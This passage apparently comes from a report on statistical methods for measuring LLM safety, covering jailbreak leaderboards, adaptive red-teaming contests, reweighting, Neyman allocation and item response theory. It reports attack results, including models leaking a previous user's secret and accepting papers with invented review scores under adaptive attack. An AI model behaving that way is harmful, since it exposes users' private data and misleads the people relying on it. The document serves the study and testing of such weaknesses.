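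*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, estimates what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for each model, so FAR.AI doesn't have to turn the uneven follow-up tests into a failure rate. The estimates are $58 for Grok 4.5, under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The search found no universal jailbreak for either of the last two, and they may not have one.

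Timm and colleagues list several differences in the test conditions, which the announcement describes as identical. In the first stage, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a medium level of reasoning, while the other two models used a high level. The researchers argue that this doesn't affect the ranking, since less reasoning generally makes a model easier to break and these two resisted the attacks anyway. The limits on answer length also varied, from about 8,000 tokens for Gemini to 128,000 for the two strongest models, but they cut off very few answers.

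The judge missed about 24% of the successful attacks in a sample that people had checked. It missed a similar share for Gemini and an earlier version of Grok, so the misses probably don't explain the gap between those two.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) goes further and uses no fixed attacks. In each of 21 scenarios, one AI model, the generator, has up to 15 rounds to make a target model break a rule. The generator sees the target's earlier replies, but the target has no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 945 contests. As targets, they failed in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of their contests respectively.

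The ranking also reverses here. Gemini was worst overall, but GPT-5.4 failed 13 of 15 contests in its own worst scenario, while the other two models each failed nine of 15 in theirs. With so few contests, the second ranking could easily be due to chance. The results still show that ranking real models by their worst case instead of their average can change the order.

### What still differs under equal effort

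When evaluators test every model with equal effort, they must still choose a limit on the number of rounds and a scoring rule. The table shows how many of 315 contests each target model failed under different choices.

| | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 rounds | 12 | 7 | 16 |
| Up to 15 rounds | 25 | 30 | 53 |
| Up to 15 rounds, broader scoring rule | 48 | 34 | 70 |

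Gemini comes last each time, but Opus and GPT-5.4 change places twice. The gaps between those two are small enough to be due to chance, so the benchmark doesn't reliably separate them. The broader rule catches more forbidden text, but it also counts cases where a model only repeats something the generator supplied.

The results also depend on which model generates the attacks. With Gemini as generator, Gemini failed 24 of 105 contests as target, and the other targets failed seven each. With GPT-5.4 as generator, GPT-5.4 and Gemini each failed seven, so an evaluator who used only GPT-5.4 to write the attacks would have found no difference between them. Fifteen rounds test a model harder when the generator happens to be good at breaking that model.

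The ranking also depends on the scenarios. Jain and colleagues measure this with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every scenario ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings have little in common. They reported 0.21 in their abstract for the ICML machine-learning conference and 0.13 in a later version of the paper, which revised the counts and corrected for ties. Random rankings would average about 0.05.

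The value is low partly because all three models tied in seven scenarios. Without those scenarios, the published counts still give only about 0.19. An overall ranking of these models therefore depends heavily on which scenarios the benchmark contains. Giving every model the same scenarios makes the ranking repeatable, but someone still has to judge whether they are the right ones.

### Where fixed tests fall short

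Fixed tests become less useful over time. XSTest uses 450 requests to check whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous and whether they answer unsafe ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page marks it as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the better models well. FAR.AI's attacks have a similar problem, since the two top-ranked models tie at zero.

Cost led Timm and colleagues to leave out attacks that adapt to the target model, but they acknowledge that such attacks can work where fixed ones stop making progress. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, the three models failed 0%, 0% and 1% of the time in the first round, so that round alone barely separates them.

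Fixed test items can also leak into training data, and developers may block a published attack without correcting the weakness behind it. Timm and colleagues expected this, so they adapted public attacks instead of copying them word for word.

Keeping the items private helps, but then outsiders can't repeat the test, and repeatability was one of the main reasons for having a fixed test. According to AISI's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive datasets and details of attacks.

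A weakness that a fixed test misses may also be specific to one model. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, a coding assistant has a previous user's secret in its context. In a larger follow-up, Opus revealed the secret in 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In another scenario, a paper's author invents better review scores. Gemini accepted the paper in 26 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none.

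A benchmark without these two scenarios would have missed both weaknesses, and even with the scenarios included, the overall averages obscure them. Some benchmarks leave out categories deliberately. Artificial Analysis, for example, excludes privacy and bias for now because the right answer often depends on context or judgement. A model with a serious privacy problem could therefore still do well on its index.

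### A fixed core and a separate follow-up

A common compromise is to give every model the same core test, compare models only on that test, and report the adaptive follow-up separately. Combining the two sets of results would again make B look worse than A.

Keeping them apart makes the comparison less precise, because using 600 tests instead of all 1,000 increases the standard error by about 29%. This hardly matters for A and B, since the gap between them is still more than three standard errors. But if two models were nearly equal, the larger error could leave the evaluator unable to rank them.

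The core may not need to be very large. Ling and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 20% of the items in some well-known ability benchmarks gave results close to those of the full set. But safety failures are often much rarer than wrong answers on an ability test, so a safety core probably can't be that small.

Gray Swan lists its benchmark scores separately from the results of its public competitions, in which people try to break anonymised models and can change their approach as they go. In the November 2026 competition, the share of successful attempts ranged from 0.3% for the strongest model to 11.4% for the weakest. These figures partly reflect how participants chose to attack each model.

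Jain and colleagues also began with a fixed set of scenarios, then ran more contests on those with the largest gaps. They reported the extra contests separately and said they had chosen the scenarios after seeing the first results. They ran each follow-up on all three models, including those that had done well. This took three times as much testing as following up on only the weakest model, but it let them compare the models within each scenario.

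Microsoft's red team also distinguishes red-teaming from safety benchmarking in its lessons from testing 100 AI products. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise don't apply their conditions to red-teaming that isn't meant as measurement. If the evaluator wants to include the 400 follow-up tests in the comparison, they need to reweight the results or put them on a shared difficulty scale, rather than just report them separately.

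## The case for adapting and then reweighting

The 400 follow-up tests in Model B's four weak cells distort its overall failure rate only if every result counts equally. An evaluator who knows how heavily the plan over-sampled a cell can give each result from that cell less weight, as pollsters do when a sample contains too many pensioners.

### From cell rates to an overall rate

The simplest method is the stratified estimate, which averages the cells' failure rates according to each cell's share of the stated mix:

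overall failure rate = Σ Wₕ × fₕ / nₕ.

Here Wₕ is the share of cell h in the mix, fₕ is its number of failures, nₕ is its number of tests, and Σ sums over all the cells. In the running example, every cell has a share of 1/60. Extra tests in a weak cell make that cell's rate more precise but don't increase its share. Pooling B's 1,000 results gives a failure rate of about 18.7%, whereas the average of the 60 cell rates, four near 40% and 56 near 2%, centres on 4.5%.

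Weighting the results one by one gives the same answer. Each cell makes up 1.7% of the mix. A weak cell received 11% of the tests (110 of 1,000), so each of its results counts as 0.15. Any other cell received 1%, so each of its results counts as 1.67. The 176 failures expected in the weak cells then count as 26.7 and the 11.2 expected elsewhere count as 18.7, for a total of 45.3 failures in 1,000 tests.

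The evaluator can now compare B with A, even though the two models faced different tests, because both rates refer to the same mix. A buyer can also change the mix later by averaging the same cell rates with different shares, without running new tests.

### Why the follow-up adds so little precision

The weights correct the average, but some plans still measure it more precisely than others. If the tests in each cell are a random sample, the variance of the stratified estimate is

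Σ Wₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ,

where pₕ is the cell's true failure rate. The term p(1 − p) is 0.24 in a weak cell and 0.0196 in any other. After the baseline, with ten tests per cell, the variance is

(4 × 0.24/10 + 56 × 0.0196/10) / 3,600 ≈ 0.000057.

Its square root, the standard error, is 0.76 percentage points. The same formula gives the other standard errors below, assuming the evaluator already knows which cells are weak. Choosing them from noisy baseline results adds a bias that these figures don't include.

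| Plan | Tests per weak cell | Tests per other cell | Standard error | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only, 600 tests | 10 | 10 | 0.76 points | 27 |
| Baseline plus 400 tests in the weak cells | 110 | 10 | 0.57 points | 187 |
| 1,000 tests spread evenly | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0.59 points | 45 |
| 1,000 tests under Neyman allocation | 50 | 14 | 0.52 points | 96 |

Concentrating the follow-up tests in the weak cells finds four times as many failures as spreading them evenly, but it measures B's overall failure rate hardly any better. After the baseline, the weak cells account for 47% of the variance. The follow-up cuts that share to 7%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the other 56 cells, which still have only ten tests each. Even unlimited testing in the weak cells would leave a standard error of 0.55 points.

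Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is the plan with the smallest possible standard error for a given number of tests. One more test in a cell reduces the variance by roughly W²p(1 − p)/n². If this gain is larger in one cell than in another, the evaluator should move a test there, and the moves stop paying when the gain is the same everywhere. That happens when each cell's number of tests is proportional to

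W × √(p(1 − p)),

or, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) puts it, to the size of the group times the standard deviation within it. The square root is 0.49 for B's weak cells and 0.14 for the others. A weak cell therefore gets 3.5 times as many tests as a strong one, although it fails 20 times as often.

When a cell fails every time, the best plan for finding failures differs even more from the best plan for estimating how often they happen. Neyman allocation would assign no more tests to that cell, because its failure rate is already certain, but a developer would want to find out what is going wrong.

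Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, say the aims of finding failures and estimating accuracy often conflict, but their results show a milder conflict. They compared 13 ways of choosing 200 test cases for 17 models trained on tasks such as spotting vulnerable code. Methods from survey statistics gave more robust accuracy estimates and didn't consistently find fewer failures. However, 15 of the 17 models were wrong on more than a quarter of the cases, so any method would have found many failures. The conflict is probably stronger for a model that seldom fails.

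The comparison also depends on the mix of requests. If half of all requests fall in B's four weak cells, the standard error is 1.2 points after the follow-up and 3.0 points with an even spread of tests. Neyman allocation would then put about 194 tests in each weak cell, more than the follow-up did.

The follow-up barely improves the estimate for Model A, which has no weak cells. A's standard error falls from 1.22 points to 1.19, compared with 0.95 if the evaluator spreads all 1,000 tests evenly. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the true gap of 5.5 points between A and B is 3.8 standard errors on the baseline alone, 4.1 after reweighting the follow-up, and 4.9 with an even spread. An even spread is therefore better for an evaluator who mainly wants to rank the models.

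### Choosing the allocation from a small baseline

The evaluator has to estimate each cell's standard deviation before using the formula, so the usual design has two stages, a small baseline and then a follow-up. *Position* (2025) proposes this design for individual questions instead of cells, with the extra tests going to the questions where a model's performance varies most across altered versions of the question.

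A first sample of ten tests per cell is very noisy. About 46 of B's 56 strong cells would pass all ten, so their estimated standard deviation would be zero and they would get no further tests. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which also uses first samples of ten, avoids this by adding half a success and half a failure to every group.

This protection reduces the benefit of adapting. With B's expected results, the rule would give each weak cell about 13 of the 400 follow-up tests, when 40 would be ideal. The evaluator would get roughly half of the possible improvement over spreading the tests evenly.

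*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work in which dividing tests among groups based on a small, noisy first sample gave a less precise estimate than dividing them evenly. *TS-Neyman* instead keeps updating its estimates as results come in, and uses Thompson sampling to choose the group where the next test is likely to reduce the variance most.

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a smaller, cheaper model instead of the target model in the first stage. The smaller model answers every question in the bank ten times, and the researchers sort the questions into five groups by how much its answers differ in meaning. They then test the target model more on the groups with less agreement. On four ability benchmarks, this method needed 22.9% fewer marked answers on average than random selection for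 the same precision. On a set of graduate-level science questions, for example, it needed 22 answers instead of 30.

Liu and colleagues allocate samples quite cautiously. They add a constant of 0.75 to a measure of uncertainty that can't exceed 0.5, so they sample the least certain group at no more than five-thirds the rate of the most certain one. Larger constants made the results worse, and a smaller one made them slightly worse.

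They also prove that the stratified estimate is correct on average for any grouping and any allocation that puts at least one test in each group, provided the evaluator chooses the allocation before seeing the target model's results. If the cheap model is bad at predicting where the target model fails, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased.

### Weighting single items

A selection rule that changes after every test, or that chooses single items instead of cells, needs a more general method called importance sampling. This method draws items from a deliberately skewed distribution, then weights each result by the item's probability in the stated mix divided by its probability of selection. An item that was ten times as likely to be selected as it would be under the stated mix gets a weight of one tenth.

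This simple weight is not quite right when the evaluator draws from a fixed bank and never uses an item twice, because each draw changes what is left. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived a correction, which they call the levelled unbiased risk estimator. With N items in the bank and M tests in total, the result of test number m gets the weight

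v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the probability with which the evaluator drew that item at that moment. If all the remaining items were equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is exactly 1. The weights also become 1 if the evaluator tests the whole bank, since there is then no selection to correct.

Suppose the bank has 10,000 items and the evaluator tests 1,000. The first item drawn gets a weight of 0.19 if it was ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, and 9.1 if it was a tenth as likely. The probability q may depend on everything the evaluator has seen so far, so the evaluator can favor categories with more failures as strongly as they like without biasing the estimate.

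The selection rule must still give every item some chance of being chosen, because items with no chance contribute nothing to the estimate, however heavily the others are weighted. If a rule never drew from B's 56 strong cells, the weighted rate would centre on 2.7% instead of 4.5%. The unweighted rate would be 40%, so the correction can turn a large overestimate into an underestimate. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random some of the time, which gives every item a chance.

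Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) applied these weights to evaluation in *Active Testing*. They draw each item with probability proportional to the error they expect the model to make on it. If the evaluator knew exactly which items would fail, a single test would be enough to measure the failure rate. With 450 failing items in a bank of 10,000, each failing item would have a 1 in 450 chance of selection, compared with a fair chance of 1 in 10,000. The first failure would therefore count as 450/10,000, or 4.5%, which is the failure rate of the whole bank.

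Real evaluators know only that some items are more likely to fail, and this changes the best rule. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use the root mean square of the expected error, which for a pass-or-fail test is the square root of the failure probability. The difference matters for B. Suppose the evaluator picks a cell at random for each of 1,000 tests and weights the results:

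| Chance of picking a cell | Share of tests in the weak cells | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all cells | 7% | 0.66 points |
| Proportional to the square root of its failure rate | 24% | 0.53 points |
| Proportional to its failure rate | 59% | 0.66 points |

Testing in proportion to the failure rate is no more precise than testing at random. It measures the weak cells very well, but it finds few failures elsewhere and each of those has a weight of 2.3, so chance variation in their number changes the estimate a lot.

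### Making the method work for language models

Kossen and colleagues used a second model, called a surrogate, to predict where the target model would go wrong, and they recommended retraining it as results came in. Retraining takes a lot of compute for large language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing it with a few worked examples in the surrogate's prompt. They also found that a surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a target with 70 billion. On text-classification tasks such as detecting hate speech, this approach typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random selection.

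One combination did badly because the rule favoured items where the target model's answer seemed most wrong, and many of those items had wrong labels. Of the 45 items with the largest apparent errors, 75% were mislabelled. A red-teaming search for failures could likewise collect acceptable responses that the judge wrongly marked as failures. In B's stratified estimate, each such mistake adds 0.17 points to the overall failure rate if it comes from a strong cell, but only 0.015 points if it comes from a weak one.

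The weights have worked less well when models write longer answers. Liu and colleagues found that the levelled estimator did no better than random selection on their benchmarks, even with an improved measure of uncertainty. When the surrogate is confident about an item that the target model fails, the item is unlikely to be selected and therefore has a large weight. A few such items can dominate the result, so they turned to stratified groups, in which all items have the same weight.

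Ashouritaklimi and colleagues keep the item weights but reduce what the weights act on. They have a cheap model predict the label of every item in the bank, and work out how large the target model's error would be if that prediction were right. For each tested item, they replace the measured error with

measured error − λ × (predicted error − average predicted error in the bank).

If the sample contains unusually hard items, their predicted errors will be above the bank's average, and the correction lowers the estimate. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction, and the estimate stays unbiased for any value fixed in advance. With the best value, the correction removes 64% of the variance if its correlation with the original estimate is 0.8, but only 9% if the correlation is 0.3. A badly chosen λ makes the estimate less precise than it would be without the correction.

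The method outperformed the levelled estimator on every task the researchers tried. It also provides mathematically justified confidence intervals, which the earlier work lacked. But the tasks were predicting numbers from tables and classifying images, not judging a chat model's behaviour. On the image tasks, plain random selection beat the levelled estimator, which is further evidence that weighting with a poor surrogate can be worse than not adapting.

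### Measuring very rare failures

Neyman allocation can reduce the number of tests much further when failures are rare and tightly clustered. With B's actual failure rates, it needs about four-fifths as many tests as an even spread. If B failed 0.02% of the time in its 56 strong cells instead of 2%, that fraction would fall to about an eighth.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied such a case. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Measuring that failure rate with a standard error of one in a million would take about ten million random tests.

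The researchers took nine school maths problems and turned them into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks. Filling the blanks in different ways gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. They tested three fairly small models, asking each model the same problem several times and taking its most common answer. They counted a wrong answer or a tie as a failure.

In three cases, more than 80% of the failures had the same value in one blank. The last column shows what that value's share would have been if failures had been equally common for every value.

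| Model | Value | Share of failures | Share if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 1 as the number for cups of water in a ratio | 86% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 2/7 as the fraction of balls that are blue | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 35 as the area of a fruit field | 81% | 11% |

These figures reflect repeated mistakes. Qwen, for example, tended to convert cups into teaspoons when the problem didn't require it, and Gemini got 35 × 43 wrong.

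Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such values automatically. It starts by drawing problems with every value equally likely. It then calculates the proportion of failures that contain each value, weighting the failures to undo any skew in the draw. It moves the chance of drawing each value a tenth of the way towards that proportion and draws again, for ten rounds in all. If 2/7 is present in 82% of the weighted failures in every round, its chance of selection rises from 3% to 11% after one round and to about 55% after ten.

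A distribution learned this way could neglect problems that the model fails for some other reason. The researchers therefore used defensive sampling, which mixes the learned distribution with the original even one. When a tenth of the mixture comes from the even distribution, every problem keeps at least a tenth of its original chance of being drawn, so no result can have a weight above 10. Mixtures with 30% and 50% from the even distribution gave broadly similar savings.

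To get a confidence interval of the same width, random testing needed between 0.95 and 156 times as many tests as this method, and most of the ratios were above 2. The 156 is an outlier, from Gemini on the fruit-field template with a majority vote over 16 answers. With a vote over four answers, the ratio on that template was 1.06, and the highest ratio for any other template and model was about 17.

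The vote matters because it filters out random slips and leaves the systematic errors, which cluster more. Most chatbot users get a single answer, so the failures they see would probably be more scattered, and Kim and colleagues expect smaller savings in that case. Their ratios also count each vote over 16 answers as one test. The gains were smallest where failures were common. On a template about popcorn, Gemini failed 2.6% of the time, its failures were spread fairly widely, and the method saved almost nothing.

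The method also needs some failures to learn from. In nine of the 27 combinations of model and template, the researchers found no failures in 100,000 problems when they took a vote over eight answers to each problem, and they left these combinations out when calculating the savings. The lowest failure rate they estimated with the method was 0.017%, which is still 17 times the five-nines level of 0.001%.

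Even so, the study gives more reason to expect failures to cluster, and it shows differences between models that an ordinary benchmark would not. On one template, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but their estimated failure rates were 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%.

### What the weights require

Kim and colleagues could calculate every weight because they had listed all the possible problems in advance. To reweight an adaptive red-team run, an evaluator needs the same three things: a known mix, a non-zero chance of selecting each item in it, and a record of the probability with which each test was chosen.

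The mix used for reweighting has to come from outside the test. Kim and colleagues made every value equally likely, which is clear but doesn't reflect how often people ask about, for example, 2/7 of some juggling balls. Without a stated mix, no one can tell what a weighted rate measures, a fault that Chouldechova and colleagues also find in many attack success rates.

Items that a generator writes freely usually fail all three conditions. No list exists of everything the generator might have written, so no item has a known share of the mix. The generator may never write some kinds of request that users send every day. Even if an evaluator could calculate the generator's probability of producing a particular wording, they would have no fair probability to compare it with.

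CART meets the conditions only in how it selects categories. Thompson sampling gives every category some chance of selection, and the evaluator could calculate that chance from the run's records. But the generator then writes each item after reading about recent failures. Suppose its items in one category fail 30% of the time, while ordinary requests in that category fail 5% of the time. Weighting the categories correctly would still leave the estimated failure rate for this category at 30%.

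Free-form text isn't always an obstacle. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) keep the request fixed and measure how often a model gives a harmful answer to it, which can be very rarely. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

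The researchers drew answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful ones more often, instead of making 10,000 attempts. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The fair probability exists here because the original model defines it. The evaluator needs both sets of probabilities, which outsiders rarely have for a proprietary model.

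For requests, the practical solution is to have the generator write a large bank of items before testing starts, then check the items and freeze the bank. The evaluator can then state each item's share, draw items adaptively and record the probability of each draw. The resulting rate describes the bank, so it is only as realistic as the items in it. Because the bank is frozen, the evaluator can write new variants to find out why an item failed only after the measured run, and should leave them out of the weighted rate.

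## The case for adapting on a shared difficulty scale

Two people who take the GMAT, an entrance exam for business schools, answer different questions and still get comparable scores. The computer gives harder questions to a candidate who is doing well, and the score accounts for their difficulty. An evaluator could test Models A and B this way. They would need to know how difficult each item is, but they wouldn't need to record how likely it was to be selected, which reweighting requires.

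The statistics behind such exams are known as item response theory. A model's average score on part of a benchmark depends on the difficulty of the chosen questions as well as the model's ability. Item response theory separates the two, which is the reason *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) gives for applying it to language models.

### The Rasch model

The simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each model one ability, θ, and each item one difficulty, β. The chance that the model passes the item is

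Pr(pass) = σ(θ − β), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In a safety test, passing means behaving acceptably, so "ability" means something like a tendency to behave safely. Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits, and a model passes half the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty. A model that passes 73% of items at difficulty 0 has an ability of 1, and so does a model that passes 50% of items at difficulty 1. Their pass rates differ by 23 points only because the second model had a harder test.

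The same equation can be written as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − β,

where p is the pass rate. If the evaluator subtracts one model's equation from another's for the same item, the difficulty cancels. The gap between two models, measured in logits, must therefore be the same on every item. This is why the evaluator may give them different items.

Some items give more information about a model's ability than others. The information from testing one item once is p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of passing. This is also the slope of the curve that relates ability to pass rate. It is highest at p = 0.5, where a small change in ability changes the pass rate most.

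| Ability minus difficulty | Pass rate | Information per test | Tests needed to match one test at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |

### One round of an adaptive test

In computerised adaptive testing, the evaluator repeatedly estimates the model's ability, gives the model the item that is most informative at that ability level, and updates the estimate.

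Suppose a model has passed an item of difficulty 0 in 25 of 40 attempts. Its estimated ability is ln(25/15), or 0.51, with a standard error of 0.33. Three items remain, with difficulties of −1.5, 0.5 and 2. The model should pass them about 88%, 50% and 18% of the time, so their information per test is 0.10, 0.25 and 0.15. The evaluator picks the item of difficulty 0.5 because it provides the most information.

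The model passes it 26 times in 40, when the estimate predicted 20, so its ability must be higher than 0.51. The new estimate is the ability at which the expected number of passes on both items equals the 51 observed:

40σ(θ) + 40σ(θ − 0.5) = 51.

The solution is θ = 0.82. The standard error falls to 0.23, and the evaluator next looks for an item with a difficulty near that value. The test ends when the estimate changes little from one item to the next. In practice, the software starts from a weak assumption about likely abilities, because otherwise the estimate for a model that passed every item would be infinite.

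### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

Most safety evaluators, unlike exam boards, don't have a large bank of questions with known difficulties. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) describe a way to build one, called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. The boundary is where a model passes about half the time. They made a separate difficulty scale for each of four categories: refusing harmful requests, over-refusal, following precise instructions, and resisting sycophancy (keeping to a correct answer when the user objects).

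For each category, the researchers produced 500 items by combining a basic request with up to three changes that make it harder, such as a length limit on a writing task. They ran each item up to 40 times on each of nine publicly downloadable reference models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They kept the items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 per category. They then estimated the difficulty of each remaining item.

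A new model first gets five items of widely differing difficulty, then up to 50 more, chosen for their information. If it seems clearly stronger or weaker than all nine reference models, a search generates new items for it. The search uses Thompson sampling, as CART does, but with a different reward:

1 − 2|p − 0.5|.

An item scores 1 if the model passes it half the time, 0.2 if the model passes it 90% of the time, and 0 if the model always fails it.

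Wang and colleagues estimate the difficulty of new items by running them on the nine reference models, whose abilities they have already estimated. They can't determine difficulty from the new model's results alone, because a 50% pass rate means that an item's difficulty equals the model's ability, and the evaluator doesn't yet know either.

The scale was checked by recalculating it with each reference model removed in turn. The items stayed in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.978, and no model's ability moved by more than 0.082 logits. But the typical change in an item's difficulty was 2.5 to 3.6 times what it would have been if the Rasch model were correct. In every category, at least one item's difficulty changed by more than 10 logits.

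The search generally found items of the right difficulty. When the researchers ran it on the reference models, the stronger ones got harder items, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.97. It did worst on harmful requests with a small DeepSeek model, where it picked items that the model passed about half the time but the scale predicted an average pass rate of 83%.

The researchers also tested five new models from other families. In 13 of the 20 combinations of model and category, the new model was within the range of the reference models. In those 13, the short adaptive test differed from a test on all the calibrated items by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 logits, depending on the category. A difference of 0.24 logits would change a predicted pass rate of 50% to 56%.

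Outside the range, the average difference reached 0.74 logits. On harmful requests, the short test put Falcon-H1R-7B at 4.9 and the full test put it at 3.6, while the strongest reference model was at about 1. New items lowered the estimate to between 3.1 and 3.3. By the Rasch formula, the strongest reference model would pass an item that hard only about 10% of the time, so the reference models give little information about exactly how hard such items are.

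The short test can also fail to show that a model is out of range. It put Phi-4-reasoning-plus at 1.8 for resisting sycophancy, below the strongest reference model's 2.2, but the full test put it at 3.1. Three of the five new models were above the range for harmful requests, although none had more than 14 billion parameters. Testing the leading commercial models would probably require many new items or a stronger set of reference models.

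### How few items are enough

A shared difficulty scale is easier to build when many models have already taken the same benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which has two authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, used answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Together, the benchmarks contained 5,255 items on harmful requests, over-refusal and truthfulness.

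They used a model with one more number per item, its discrimination a:

Pr(pass) = σ(a(θ − β)).

An item with high discrimination sharply separates models just above its difficulty from those just below it. Its information is a²p(1 − p), where a is its discrimination and p is its pass rate, so doubling the discrimination makes an item four times as informative at the same pass rate. The Rasch model assumes that all items discriminate equally, but the data did not fit this assumption on any of the eight benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that adding discrimination made predictions worse in all four of their categories, but they had only nine models to estimate it from.

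Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated the items on three-quarters of the models and tested the method on the rest. About ten adaptively chosen items estimated a model's full score on three benchmarks (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard) with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The adaptive items also ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks did, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, while using 97% to 99% fewer tests.

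Much of that saving comes simply from using a small sample. With 25 items, the advantage of adaptive over random selection shrank to between 4% and 21%, and with 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score on all eight, adaptation kept helping at larger sample sizes, and random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly uneven gains on six benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 reproduced the ranking of models with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On HarmBench, random selection did just as well as adaptive selection. On SafetyBench, random selection needed about 556 items to reach a correlation of 0.90, while the adaptive method hadn't reached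 it after 3,000.

In both studies, success means predicting the score or ranking that the full benchmark would have given. An evaluator who tests further where a model failed wants to know which cells are weak. A ten-item test can cover at most ten of 60 cells, and it is shorter because it omits the tests that would have revealed any weak cells among the rest.

### How a weak cell breaks the scale

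Model A passes 90% of the time in every cell, which corresponds to an ability of 2.2 logits if the items have a difficulty of 0. Model B passes 60% of the time in its four weak cells and 98% of the time elsewhere. Under the Rasch model, the gap between A and B in logits should be the same in every cell.

| | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's four weak cells | 2.2 | 0.4 | +1.8 |
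| Other 56 cells | 2.2 | 3.9 | −1.7 |

The gap changes sign, so one ability score per model can't describe these two models. The Rasch model assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for every model, but four cells are much harder than the rest for B and not for A. Adding a discrimination parameter doesn't solve the problem because, as *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out, the model with the higher ability must still have the higher predicted chance of passing every item.

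The failure matters most in an adaptive test. If the reference models resemble A, all the items have the same estimated difficulty, and the selection rule does not favor B's weak cells. B's estimated ability then depends on which cells the items come from, which the shared scale was supposed to prevent. Items from the weak cells would put the estimate near 0.4, well below A's, and items from the other cells would put it near 3.9, well above A's.

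Searching for items with a 50% pass rate, as Dynamic Boundary Evaluation does, would help somewhat. If all the items in a cell had the same pass rate, those in B's weak cells would get a reward of 0.8 and those elsewhere 0.04. But, as with Neyman allocation, the priority falls once a model fails more than half the time, so a cell with a 90% failure rate would get the same priority as one with a 10% failure rate.

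The search is also designed to choose items that the model fails about 50% of the time, however safe the model is, so the result is the difficulty of those items. This is a good way to measure safety, but it doesn't show a developer which faults are most urgent.

### Finding items and models that don't fit

Exam boards have long dealt with questions that are unfair to one group of candidates. A question shows differential item functioning if candidates with the same overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group, which is different from one group having higher average ability.

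In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used results from 81 models to look for such items in HarmBench. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in the same range of estimated ability. The two developers' models still passed at different rates on 13 of 398 items.

Most of these differences disappeared, with only one item still showing a difference, when the researchers replaced the single ability score with separate scores for direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The three scores also predicted unseen results better than one. The copyright items differed most from the others, probably because a model can reproduce a text only if it memorised it in training. However, the researchers caution that the separate scores are calculated from the same items they are used to check, so they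 could hide a real difference between developers.

A similar approach can handle contexts. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) separates a model's general safety from its extra weakness in a particular language, and a prompt's general difficulty from its extra difficulty in that language. This works only if some prompts are equally difficult in every language, because these prompts serve as anchors that keep the scale the same across languages. To do the same for B's weak cells, an evaluator would need anchors that connect all 60 cells.

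Comparing groups also needs several models per group, so it can't be used to examine a weak cell in a single new model. Stewart and colleagues required at least eight models per group. An evaluator with only one model can instead check whether its pattern of answers is plausible. A model that fails easy items while passing hard ones gets a poor "person-fit" score, even if its overall pass rate is normal.

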